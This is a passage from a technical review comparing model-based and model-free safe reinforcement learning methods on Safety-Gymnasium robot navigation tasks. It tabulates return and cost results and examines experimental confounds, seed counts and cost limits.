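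Even so, Safe SLAC remained sensitive to its settings. On DoggoGoal1 it earned a far higher return than the other methods but finished slightly over the limit. Tripling the speed of λ made the policy much safer but lowered the return.

### Pushing the cost towards zero

LAMBDA and Safe SLAC target fewer than 25 unsafe steps per episode. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) targets almost none. It builds on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer with more stable training, and has three variants. The first trains a policy on imagined sequences with a λ, much as LAMBDA does. The second plans before each step, and the third adds a λ to the planner's scoring.

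The planner has to decide whether a short imagined sequence fits a limit that applies to a whole episode. It scales the predicted cost up:

estimated episodic cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

where H is the length of the plan and L the length of the episode. As with the planners described earlier, a limit of 25 leaves no room for even one predicted unsafe step in a 15-step plan. If too few sequences pass, the planner picks those with the lowest cost. If enough pass, it picks those with the highest estimated reward.

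Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, for two million steps and with five runs each. The variant that trains a policy earned a similar reward to LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. The same reduction applied to LAMBDA's average final cost of 16.3 on SG6 would leave about one unsafe step per episode. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the return of DreamerV3, which does not use the cost signal.

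This reduction doesn't help a designer who can tolerate 25 unsafe steps, since LAMBDA already satisfied that limit on SG6, but it is the more useful result for a robot whose every collision matters. The PointPush1 result is surprising because LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both failed on that task with a camera. The stronger world model may explain it, or a difference between the tasks in the old and new suites.

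All the baselines on the camera tasks were model-based, so those results don't show how model-based and model-free methods compare. To compare them, Huang and colleagues used OmniSafe's code to train CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and two other model-free methods on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with vector inputs (motion sensors and lidar in place of a camera). They report that SafeDreamer beat all five on both reward and cost, and attribute the model-free methods' low returns to learning by trial and error from limited data. That explanation implies that the runs were too short for an on-policy method to finish learning, so the comparison shows which method learns faster but not which is better after full training.

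### Both families on the same sensors

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. They compared their own method, SPOWL, with TD-MPC2, SafeDreamer, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They gave every method the same vector inputs and stopped every run at five million environment steps. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, a model-based method with no safety mechanism, which serves as the unsafe reference. CVPO is a model-free off-policy method.

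SPOWL's model has no decoder and learns only to predict its own next state, the reward, the cost, and the long-term values of reward and cost. SPOWL trains a cautious policy in this model with a λ, and also plans three steps ahead. The planner first simulates action sequences that the policy would choose and averages their predicted reward and cost. A planned sequence has to be at least as good as the policy's average on both, rather than meet a fixed limit. Before the robot moves, SPOWL uses its critics to compare the first planned action with the policy's action, and the robot carries out the planned one only if it scores no worse on either reward or cost.

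Latyshev and colleagues designed the moving threshold after testing fixed ones. When the planner used long-term cost estimates with a low limit, it rejected almost every plan, because the early policy was unsafe and its predicted costs were high. As a result, the robot explored little and learned little. With a high limit, unsafe steps rose steeply. Estimating cost over only the three planned steps also worked poorly, since even a limit of one unsafe step per plan allows about 70 in a 200-step episode.

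The table gives return first and final episodic cost second. Numbers in brackets are cost limits, and PPO-Lagrangian appears with two of them.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
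| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
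| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

The same study reports cost rates, given here as unsafe steps per 1,000 training steps. A run that stayed at a limit of 25 throughout would have a rate of 25.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 13.3 | 51.5 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
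| PointGoal2 | 28.0 | 164.1 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| PointButton1 | 26.9 | 121.9 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.3 | 56.3 | 12.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 28.6 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| AntGoal1 | 27.5 | 68.2 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 63.8 | 46.6 | 59.8 |
| Average | 20.8 | 80.5 | 17.4 | 26.0 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 35.9 |

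SPOWL had the highest return of any method with a safety mechanism on six of the seven tasks. On PointButton1 it tied with CVPO, whose cost was ten times as high. SPOWL's final cost never exceeded 5.4.

The five-million-step cap puts the on-policy methods at a disadvantage, since Ray and colleagues trained them for at least twice as long. But the cap does not explain all of the difference. CPO reached 20.52 on PointGoal1 and 12.73 on DoggoGoal1 in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium runs, which the cap did not affect, well below SPOWL's 26.9 and 19.0.

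The advantage in unsafe training steps is smaller. When all runs were the same length, SPOWL took on average between a fifth and a half fewer unsafe steps than the model-free methods. LAMBDA's reduction relative to TRPO-Lagrangian looked many times larger because LAMBDA stopped sooner. The shorter run helps only if training stops as soon as the policy is good enough. If the robot keeps learning for a fixed period, the only benefit is the lower rate of unsafe steps.

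TD-MPC2 took more unsafe steps than every other method on every task, and nearly four times as many as SPOWL on average. Both use the same kind of model, so the difference comes from how SPOWL uses the predicted cost.

SafeDreamer was the safest method in training and came close to zero final cost on most tasks, but it sacrificed most of the return to do so. On CarGoal1 its return was 6.6, while the model-free methods with a cost limit of 25 had returns between 18.4 and 21.6. On PointButton1 its return was almost zero. This contradicts the finding by Huang and colleagues that SafeDreamer beats model-free methods on reward for the same two vector tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Run length could explain part of the conflict, since model-free methods catch up as training goes on. Tuning could explain another part, because Huang and colleagues ran their own method, while Latyshev and colleagues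 ran someone else's. The cost limits also differ, since SafeDreamer aims for nearly zero while CPO and CVPO were allowed up to 25.

Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned the two tasks with legged robots, AntGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, while SafeDreamer stagnated. Their table supports this only weakly. On DoggoGoal1 every model-free method had a return of 0, below SafeDreamer's 1.1. On AntGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian reached 5.1 and CVPO 4.3, above SafeDreamer's 0.2 but far below SPOWL's 38.9, so "learned" overstates the result. SafeDreamer failed with Ant at least partly because its program needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and an Ant episode can end earlier. Latyshev and colleagues say that it could not begin collecting data there, but their table lists a cost rate for it.

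Cost rates can't be interpreted on their own, as the DoggoGoal1 results show. CPO had the lowest rate, 22.4, but learned nothing. SPOWL's rate was 28.6, but by the end of training its robot walked to goals and almost never touched a hazard.

The paper reports a spread for each score but not the number of seeds. Some spreads are wide, such as SafeDreamer's return of 12.5 ± 7.2 on PointPush1 and CVPO's cost of 41.5 ± 44.1 on AntGoal1. The gaps between SPOWL and the model-free methods are mostly much larger than these spreads.

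### Results from 2026

The same three researchers, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, returned to these tasks a year later in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, ITES, splits the agent into a high-level policy that picks a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy that drives the robot to it. A learned cost model estimates whether each subgoal is safe. A small ensemble predicts where the low-level policy would take the robot within the next few steps, and the cost model estimates whether that position is safe too. ITES is closer to the models of the previous section because its ensemble predicts sensor readings rather than a compressed state, but it is relevant here because the paper compares it with SafeDreamer.

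Gorbov and colleagues used five seeds and a cost limit of 40 on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and a harder version of PointGoal1 that pays a reward only when the robot reaches the goal. Some of the results, with return first and final cost second:

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointGoal1, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 / 32.8 | 18.3 / 21.7 | 8.6 / 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 22.9 |
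| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 6.9 / 32.6 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 15.8 / 56.2 | 8.2 / 53.7 | 0.1 / 64.7 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 0 | 0.5 / 3.2 |

ITES has the highest return in every column, but the ranking depends on the choice of 40 as the cost limit. Under Safety Gym's usual limit of 25, ITES would exceed the limit on PointGoal1 and on the sparse version. Gorbov and colleagues don't list SPOWL, which had already reached a return of 26.9 on PointGoal1 with a cost of 1.5, and 31.3 on CarGoal1 with a cost of 1.0.

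The SafeDreamer scores on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, including the spreads, match those in the SPOWL paper to the last digit, so they are almost certainly copies from the earlier runs. The table therefore includes a SafeDreamer agent trained for nearly zero cost alongside a cost limit of 40, and Gorbov and colleagues describe its caution as suboptimal under that limit. SafeDreamer might have scored higher if rerun with the limit set to 40.

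The sparse task is the more informative one. SafeDreamer earned almost nothing on it, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute to rewards being so rare in training that its reward model learns to predict none. FOCOPS, which is model-free and on-policy, earned 7.6, close to ITES and 15 times SafeDreamer's return, at a lower cost than ITES. This result is at odds with their statement that simple model-free methods can't solve the task. A learned model helps only if the data contain examples of what it has to predict, and goals are as rare in this task as collisions usually are.

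According to Gorbov and colleagues, the published code for Jayant and Bhatnagar's model-based PPO-Lagrangian trains with the true positions of the obstacles instead of lidar readings, which is a reason to discount its result in the previous section. They therefore left its scores out of the comparison on the two ordinary tasks. On the sparse task, it scored 6.2 even with this help, slightly less than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

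Gorbov and colleagues also measured running time. ITES took 12 hours and SafeDreamer took 34 hours for the same number of environment steps in Safety Gym on the same graphics card.

### Disagreements about how to build the model

These studies all support the use of critics. As and colleagues put Liu and colleagues' filtering planner inside LAMBDA's world model, and it performed far worse than LAMBDA's policy. Without critics, nothing led the planner to search for a goal that was out of view, whereas LAMBDA learned to rotate until the goal appeared. Huang and colleagues gave a similar planner the simulator itself in place of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. They attribute this to its short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. Planning a few steps ahead is evidently not enough even with a perfect model, but SPOWL can use a horizon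 of only three steps because its critics estimate what follows.

Researchers disagree about whether the model should reconstruct what the robot observes. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss strongly affects how far SafeDreamer can reduce cost. Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL and found no gain in safety and clearly lower return. The inputs may explain the difference. A camera image contains hazards that the reward barely depends on, and a model that doesn't have to reconstruct the image may drop them, a danger Wang and colleagues describe. A lidar reading is already a compact list of distances to hazards, and predicting cost may be enough to keep that information in the state.

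The results for LAMBDA and SPOWL also differ on pessimism, but they concern different quantities. LAMBDA takes the worst cost estimate from five sampled models, and As and colleagues found this safer and more rewarding than following the average prediction. The averaging version failed altogether on PointButton1. Latyshev and colleagues compared the worst, best and average estimates from SPOWL's five cost critics as training targets. The worst made the critics overestimate cost and spoiled the policy, the best led to dangerous violations, and the average worked. Overestimates in a critic's target feed into the next target and accumulate, while an overestimated cost in one imagined sequence does not carry over in the same way.

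Huang and colleagues claim that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the start of training. In their SPOWL study, Latyshev and colleagues measured 16 unsafe steps per 1,000 for it on PointGoal1, or 80,000 over five million steps, even though its final policies took only about 10 per episode. They acknowledge that SPOWL also has violations before a good policy emerges. Yarden As and colleagues suggest giving the agent the rule for what counts as unsafe in advance, so that it could learn to avoid hazards from imagined collisions alone. The model would still have to learn how the robot moves from real driving before its imagined collisions were useful.

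## The two families run in one library, OmniSafe

Most comparisons so far set a new method against baselines that used different sensors or trained for much longer. OmniSafe runs both families from one codebase, and its developers have published return and cost for its on-policy, off-policy and model-based methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These results still don't give a fair comparison, because the developers trained each group for a different number of steps, with different cost limits, and gave the model-based methods a different version of the environment.

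### The tables side by side

The model-based results cover only PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports results after one million environment steps with a cost limit of 1, and its script trains five seeds per method. Two of the six methods, PETS and LOOP, ignore cost. PETS plans with an ensemble of learned models, and LOOP adds a policy and critics that learn from a replay buffer, much as in SAC. SafeLOOP is LOOP with a cost limit. CCE is an older planner that also takes predicted cost into account. RCE, the planner of Liu and colleagues, guards against model error with worst-case scoring, and CAP, the planner of Ma and colleagues, does so with an uncertainty penalty.

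The on-policy results are from OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The off-policy results for these two tasks are from OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, after 3 million steps with the same limit. The table gives return, then episodic cost. TD3-PID sets λ with the controller of Stooke and colleagues.

| Method | Steps | Cost limit | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 |
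|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 1 million | None | 27.66 / 49.16 | 33.07 / 61.20 |
| LOOP | 1 million | None | 25.08 / 55.23 | 25.41 / 62.64 |
| SafeLOOP | 1 million | 1 | 22.94 / 0.04 | 22.09 / 0.16 |
| CCE | 1 million | 1 | 24.98 / 1.87 | 27.60 / 1.03 |
| RCE | 1 million | 1 | 25.39 / 2.46 | 29.08 / 1.02 |
| CAP | 1 million | 1 | 9.45 / 0.64 | 23.33 / 0.48 |
| TRPO | 10 million | None | 27.20 / 45.88 | 36.60 / 55.58 |
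| PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 25 | 12.96 / 25.80 | 13.27 / 21.72 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 25 | 18.51 / 22.98 | 27.04 / 26.80 |
| CPO | 10 million | 25 | 20.46 / 28.84 | 25.52 / 43.32 |
| SAC | 3 million | None | 27.04 / 67.57 | 35.71 / 54.73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 million | 25 | 21.45 / 19.17 | 10.83 / 22.67 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 million | 25 | 25.27 / 28.00 | 7.31 / 33.83 |
| TD3-PID | 3 million | 25 | 18.76 / 12.17 | 27.28 / 9.50 |

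Taken at face value, the results strongly favor the planners. On PointGoal1, RCE's return was 24% higher than that of CPO, the best of the three constrained on-policy methods in the table, with less than a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the steps. SafeLOOP also had a higher return than CPO and almost never entered a hazard.

CAP is the exception. Its return on PointGoal1 was 9.45 ± 8.62, so some seeds probably learned the task and others hardly improved. On CarGoal1 its return was much higher, at 23.33 ± 6.34.

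### Steps and cost limits

The planners are at a disadvantage because they trained for a tenth as many steps as the on-policy methods and a third as many as the off-policy methods. The tables therefore contain no comparison at equal steps. The developers publish one-million-step curves for on-policy methods on the velocity tasks, but their navigation results are only for runs of 10 million steps. Their default on-policy batch is 20,000 steps, so a run of one million would have 50 updates. By the earlier estimate from SafePO's settings, λ needs about 29 updates to reach 1. TRPO-Lagrangian would probably look much worse after one million steps than it does in the table.

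The developers chose 3 million steps for the off-policy methods, explaining that the critics need more data to become accurate in tasks with so much randomness. This is reasonable for showing what each method can do, but it gives the slower learners more time.

A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 25 is expected to use that allowance, so TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 22.98 on PointGoal1 is a success. It is misleading to call the planner SafeLOOP 575 times as safe because its cost is 0.04, since TRPO-Lagrangian was not trained to push its cost further below the limit.

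PPO-Lagrangian might not have met a tighter limit. In the SPOWL study, it still ended with a cost of 13.5 on PointGoal1 when its limit was 2. Planners would gain little from a looser limit, because the return of PETS, which has no limit, was only 2.27 higher than RCE's on PointGoal1 and 3.99 higher on CarGoal1. A rerun with the same limit for every algorithm would therefore probably leave the planners ahead on return, whether that limit was 1 or 25.

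### What the model-based environments reveal

The model-based script trains on environments whose names end in "-modelbased". According to the source code of OmniSafe (2023), each of these loads the ordinary Safety-Gymnasium task, so the robot faces the same arena and hazards, and passes on its reward and cost unchanged. The results without a cost limit also suggest this. On PointGoal1, the model-based PETS had a return of 27.66 and a cost of 49.16, and the model-free TRPO had 27.20 and 45.88.

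The observations are different. The model-based version of PointGoal1 replaces the usual 60 numbers with 29, by a count from the code:

- seven readings from the motion sensors
- two coordinates for the goal, relative to the robot
- sixteen coordinates for the eight hazards, also relative to the robot
- two numbers for the robot's heading and two for its position in the arena

The planner thus gets the exact position of every hazard, in the same order at every step, which lidar bins don't provide.

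Switching on the environment's lidar setting doesn't give the two families the same inputs, though the documentation might suggest that it does. In this code, the setting changes only the declared format of the observation. The functions that reset the arena and move the robot return coordinates either way, and the planners build their models for coordinates.

The code also contains a formula for the cost:

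cost = 1 if the distance to any hazard's centre is at most 0.2, otherwise 0

In OmniSafe's versions of RCE, SafeLOOP and CAP, the learned model applies this formula to each predicted state to calculate the cost, unless the experimenter changes a setting so that the networks predict the cost themselves. The published runs probably used the formula. None of the methods has a formula for the reward, so the networks have to learn the reward from data.

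This gives OmniSafe's RCE an easier problem than the original RCE, which had to learn the cost. A planner with the formula doesn't have to enter a hazard to learn that hazards are bad. It only has to learn how the sixteen coordinates change as the robot drives and turns, which it can learn as well from safe driving as from unsafe driving. Model-free methods still have to learn the danger from collisions, so the formula removes much of what the experiment should test.

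OmniSafe also leaves steps where the goal jumps to a new position out of the model's training data, because a network trained to predict those jumps would learn nonsense. The learned reward therefore never includes the bonus for reaching a goal, but the reward for getting closer is enough to guide the agent.

OmniSafe's training loop also lets an experimenter hold each action for several environment steps. If a planner held each action for five steps, a plan of eight actions would cover 40 steps instead of eight for the same computation. The loop counts every repeated step, so the total of one million is accurate.

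### RCE over its own limit

RCE's cost on PointGoal1 was 2.46 ± 0.58, against a limit of 1. If the spread is a standard deviation over five seeds, the standard error is about 0.26 and the excess is more than five times that, so noise is unlikely to explain it. CCE's cost of 1.87 ± 1.27 was also over the limit, but with that spread the excess could be chance. On CarGoal1 both methods' costs ended almost exactly at 1.

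Model error may be the cause, since a robot can clip a hazard's edge by misjudging its path by only a few hundredths of a unit. The cost limit may also be the cause. The code passes it directly to the planner. If the planner compares it with the cost of one short plan instead of a whole episode, it will accept plans with one predicted unsafe step, and an episode can include many such plans.

In practice, 2.46 is still only about one unsafe step in 400. But under the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues, RCE fails the constraint, so it ranks below CAP, whose return is little more than a third as high. With the limit at 25, both are feasible in the same runs, and RCE ranks above CAP, with the highest return of the four safe planners.

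RCE's worst-case scoring did not make it safer than CCE on either task. After a million steps, the networks may agree so closely that the worst prediction hardly differs from the average. The formula would also remove any disagreement about which states are unsafe. Liu and colleagues found RCE's large advantage in the first 10,000 steps, when data were scarce.

CAP's trouble may also come from the limit of 1. Under Ma and colleagues' published update rule, an episode with 49 unsafe steps raises the uncertainty penalty's weight by 48, and an episode with none lowers it by one. A bad start could take dozens of episodes without unsafe steps to undo. OmniSafe also bases the update on an average over the last 50 episodes, so the weight can keep rising after the robot has stopped hitting anything. With Ma and colleagues' limit of 152 on HalfCheetah, this imbalance hardly arises. This explanation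 is a guess, because OmniSafe may use a different step rule for the weight, but excessive caution would produce few unsafe steps and a low, erratic return.

### The off-policy methods come closer

The planners' large lead in return over PPO-Lagrangian nearly disappears against model-free methods that reuse old data. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian earned 21.45 within its cost limit, close to SafeLOOP's 22.94. On CarGoal1, TD3-PID earned 27.28 at a cost of 9.50, a higher return than SafeLOOP or CAP and only 6% below RCE. These two model-free methods used lidar and had no cost formula, but they took three times as many steps as the planners, and TD3-PID's cost was still far from zero.

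However, neither method did well on both tasks. SAC-Lagrangian earned only 10.83 on CarGoal1, and TD3-PID earned 18.76 on PointGoal1, less than CPO. Taking the best off-policy result for each task therefore overstates how well the off-policy methods did. RCE, CCE and SafeLOOP each earned at least 22 on both tasks.

The averages can also hide unsafe runs. SAC-PID, which is not in the table above, had a cost of 6.67 ± 14.91 on CarGoal1, apparently well within the limit. If these figures are the mean and sample standard deviation of five seeds, only one set of results fits: four runs with no unsafe steps and one that broke the limit with a cost of 33.3. Some of the other four may have met the limit by staying still, since the return was 16.21 ± 12.65.

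### What survives the differences

The planners achieved high return with near-zero cost on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. RCE kept 92% of PETS's return on PointGoal1 and SafeLOOP kept 91% of LOOP's, while TRPO-Lagrangian kept 68% of TRPO's and SAC-Lagrangian kept 79% of SAC's. The planners had shorter runs and a stricter limit, but both put them at a disadvantage, so neither can explain this result. Their access to exact coordinates and the cost formula can explain some of it, but the tables don't show how much. The results show that a planner that knows where the hazards are and what counts as a collision can learn to drive around them within a million steps.

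The results omit the number of unsafe steps in training. The model-based code logs return and episodic cost as averages over the last 50 episodes and keeps no running total. Each method also begins with a period of random actions, which count toward the million steps, and the final cost does not show how many hazards the robot entered in that period.

A rough bound is possible for unsafe steps over whole runs. If TRPO-Lagrangian stayed at its final cost of 22.98 for all 10,000 episodes on PointGoal1, it took about 230,000 unsafe steps. RCE at its final cost for 1,000 episodes would have taken about 2,500. Even at PETS's cost throughout, RCE would have taken about 49,000, roughly a fifth of the TRPO-Lagrangian estimate. RCE therefore almost certainly took fewer unsafe steps in total, but the bound does not show which method was safer per step during training. The developers could probably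 work out the totals from their raw logs, because twenty successive 50-episode averages cover a million-step run.

OmniSafe's model-based environments exist only for the Goal task at levels 0 and 1, with the Point, Car and Ant robots, and the developers report results for two of these six combinations. The cost formula covers only hazards, and the coordinates omit the vases, which also add to the cost at level 2. A vase can slide and turn when hit, so the distance to its centre would not be enough to detect contact.

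The level-2 and Button tasks are where constrained on-policy methods do worst, so a model-based result there would be the most informative:

| Task | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO with early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 25.61 / 202.26 | 4.64 / 26.00 | 2.50 / 40.84 | 8.62 / 25.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 32.17 / 190.74 | 3.65 / 39.98 | 3.56 / 32.66 | 7.12 / 23.37 |
| PointButton1 | 30.61 / 134.38 | 6.93 / 31.16 | 4.04 / 40.00 | 9.52 / 25.00 |
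| CarButton1 | 21.98 / 343.22 | −0.38 / 37.54 | 0.82 / 37.86 | 4.34 / 25.00 |

TRPO-Lagrangian kept 68% of TRPO's return on PointGoal1 but only 18% on PointGoal2. The early-termination method ends an episode once the robot reaches the cost limit of 25, so its cost can't go higher. It had a higher return than the two ordinary constrained methods on all four tasks, but a cost of exactly 25.00 with no spread, as on PointGoal2, means that every test episode reached the limit. In a real building, somebody would have to stop the robot after its twenty-fifth collision. The unconstrained scores show how much return is available on these tasks, but OmniSafe's tables don't show whether a planner could achieve it safely.

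### The run that would settle it

OmniSafe already contains most of what a proper test needs. The test would compare TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, RCE and SafeLOOP. The most useful comparison is between SAC-Lagrangian and SafeLOOP, because SafeLOOP also has a SAC-style policy and critics but adds a learned model and a planner. Each method would train on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, with either coordinates or lidar as observations and a limit of either 1 or 25. With five seeds per setting, that makes 160 runs.

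By default, the planners would have to learn the cost from data, as the model-free methods do. Forty more runs on PointGoal1, using the two planners with the formula, would measure the formula's effect. The same formula works for lidar, since a robot is within 0.2 of a hazard exactly when some hazard bin reads at least 0.93. PointGoal2 would need new code to add the vases' coordinates.

Every run would last 3 million steps except TRPO-Lagrangian's, which would continue to 10 million to rule out early stopping as the reason for its result. The runs would total about 880 million environment steps, 8% of what Ray and colleagues used in 2019, but the planners' share would take much longer to compute because they plan at every step. The program would count unsafe steps from the first random action and record the total at 1 million, 3 million and, for TRPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps. It would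 also record how many unsafe steps each run took before it first reached a set return within its limit and stayed there.

If SAC-Lagrangian with coordinates matched SafeLOOP, most of the planners' advantage in the current tables would come from better observations and reused data. If the planners still took far fewer unsafe steps with lidar observations, with a learned cost and on PointGoal2, the advantage would come from the learned model.

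## How results depend on seeds, cost limits and implementation

The test proposed at the end of the previous section uses five seeds per setting, which is typical in this field. Five runs are enough to distinguish two methods only if the difference between the methods is large compared with the variation between runs of the same method. The cost limit and the software library can also change a result, sometimes by more than the choice of algorithm does.

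### How large a gap the seeds can detect

The seed fixes the networks' starting weights, the layouts and the random part of each action. Small differences early in a run tend to grow, because the policy collects the data it later learns from.

If returns have a standard deviation of s between runs and two methods have n runs each, the gap between their average returns has a standard error of s√(2/n). The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds a certain multiple of that error, and the multiple grows as n shrinks. Most studies use two to five runs, though *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used ten.

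| Runs per method | Smallest significant gap | The same gap if s = 5 | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 s | 21.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 3 | 2.3 s | 11.3 | Ray and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Hogewind and colleagues |
| 5 | 1.5 s | 7.3 | As and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues, Gorbov and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 4.7 | Cheng and colleagues |

Unconstrained agents earn about 27 on PointGoal1. With two seeds and s = 5, the gap between two methods would be statistically significant only if one learned nearly the whole task and the other almost nothing. Averages over many tasks are more reliable. Ray and colleagues ran only three seeds per environment, but they used 18 environments, for a total of 54 runs per algorithm.

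OmniSafe's results on PointGoal1 make a good worked example. TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 18.51 ± 3.83 and PPO-Lagrangian 12.96 ± 6.95. Assume that the ± is the standard deviation over five seeds. The standard error of the difference is then

√(3.83²/5 + 6.95²/5) ≈ 3.55

The gap of 5.55 is 1.6 standard errors, so it is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 14, so the data are compatible with TRPO-Lagrangian being anywhere from slightly worse to twice as good. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, ten seeds would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero. An experimenter would need about 17 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

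The assumption may be wrong, because OmniSafe's table of safe methods does not define its ±. Five numbers that cannot be negative have a standard deviation of at most √5, or 2.24, times their average, and they reach it when four of them are zero. FOCOPS has a cost of 37.92 ± 111.81 on PointGoal2, a ratio of 2.9, so that spread must cover more than five values. They are probably single test episodes. Nearly all the average costs in the table are multiples of 0.02, as averages of whole numbers over 50 episodes would be, and the benchmark script has five seeds. (A few, such as 48.43 for PPO with a PID controller on PointGoal2, fit 30 episodes and not 50, which suggests three seeds.)

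If PPO-Lagrangian's 6.95 is a spread over 50 episodes, some of it is variation between episodes of the same run. In the extreme case where all of it is, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.0 and the gap becomes significant. Whether the gap is significant therefore depends on what an undefined symbol means. Publishing each seed's average would show which reading is correct.

### Intervals, trimmed averages and lopsided costs

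An interval estimate gives a range of plausible values for an average. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate one. Given five runs, a program draws five at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages.

In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended such intervals for reinforcement learning in general, along with the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores from all tasks and seeds, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. On SG6 with five seeds there are 30 scores, so it drops seven at each end and averages the other 16. Using the interquartile mean would have kept one inflated score on DoggoGoal1 from doubling LAMBDA's average over the six tasks.

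The interquartile mean is a poor choice for unsafe steps. SAC-PID's average cost of 6.67 on CarGoal1 is consistent with four runs with no unsafe steps and one with 33.3. In that case, trimming the best and worst runs leaves an average of zero and drops the only run that broke the limit. A bootstrap interval for the ordinary mean spans 0 to 20, so five runs establish little. The ordinary mean is also what matters to someone who pays for repairs, because the expected bill depends on the bad runs as well as the typical ones. It is probably sensible to report the interquartile mean for return, and the mean, its interval and the worst run for unsafe steps.

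Total unsafe steps are more skewed than return for two reasons. First, a robot's driving speed limits how quickly it can reach goals, so successful runs have similar returns, while unsafe steps can range from zero to 1,000 in an episode. A robot that stalls in a hazard collects hundreds at once. Five episodes in 50 with about 380 unsafe steps each, and none in the other 45, would give roughly FOCOPS's 37.92 ± 111.81. Second, the total includes every early mistake, whereas the final return depends only on the last policy.

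Suppose four runs take 5,000 unsafe steps each and a fifth, which is slow to learn, takes 100,000. The mean is 24,000, the median is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 42,500, so the range 24,000 ± 42,500 includes negative totals, which are impossible.

Some comparisons hold even when a paper doesn't report the spread between runs. Liu and colleagues give only average unsafe steps in the first 10,000 steps, but multiplying an average by the three runs gives the total. On PointGoal1, RCE's three runs took 48 unsafe steps in total, so its worst run took at most 48, while MPC-CEM averaged 184 per run. On the other three tasks, RCE's three runs together also took fewer unsafe steps than MPC-CEM averaged per run.

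### What happens when the limit is tight

The usual cost limit of 25 is a convention, and several experiments have tested other limits. Liu and colleagues trained CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 at a range of limits for 10 million steps per run, using the code released with Safety Gym. Return fell sharply at small limits, and they concluded that neither method could approach the planners' return at the same level of violations. This is better evidence than a comparison at one limit, which might suit one of the methods, although the difference in observations remains.

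Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25 on seven tasks, and wrote that the limit of 2 gave the worst results on both reward and safety. Their table supports the claim about reward. The stricter limit gave a lower return on six tasks and the same return, zero, on DoggoGoal1. On safety the table is more mixed:

| PPO-Lagrangian, seven tasks | Limit 2 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
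| Average final cost | 19.2 | 26.7 |
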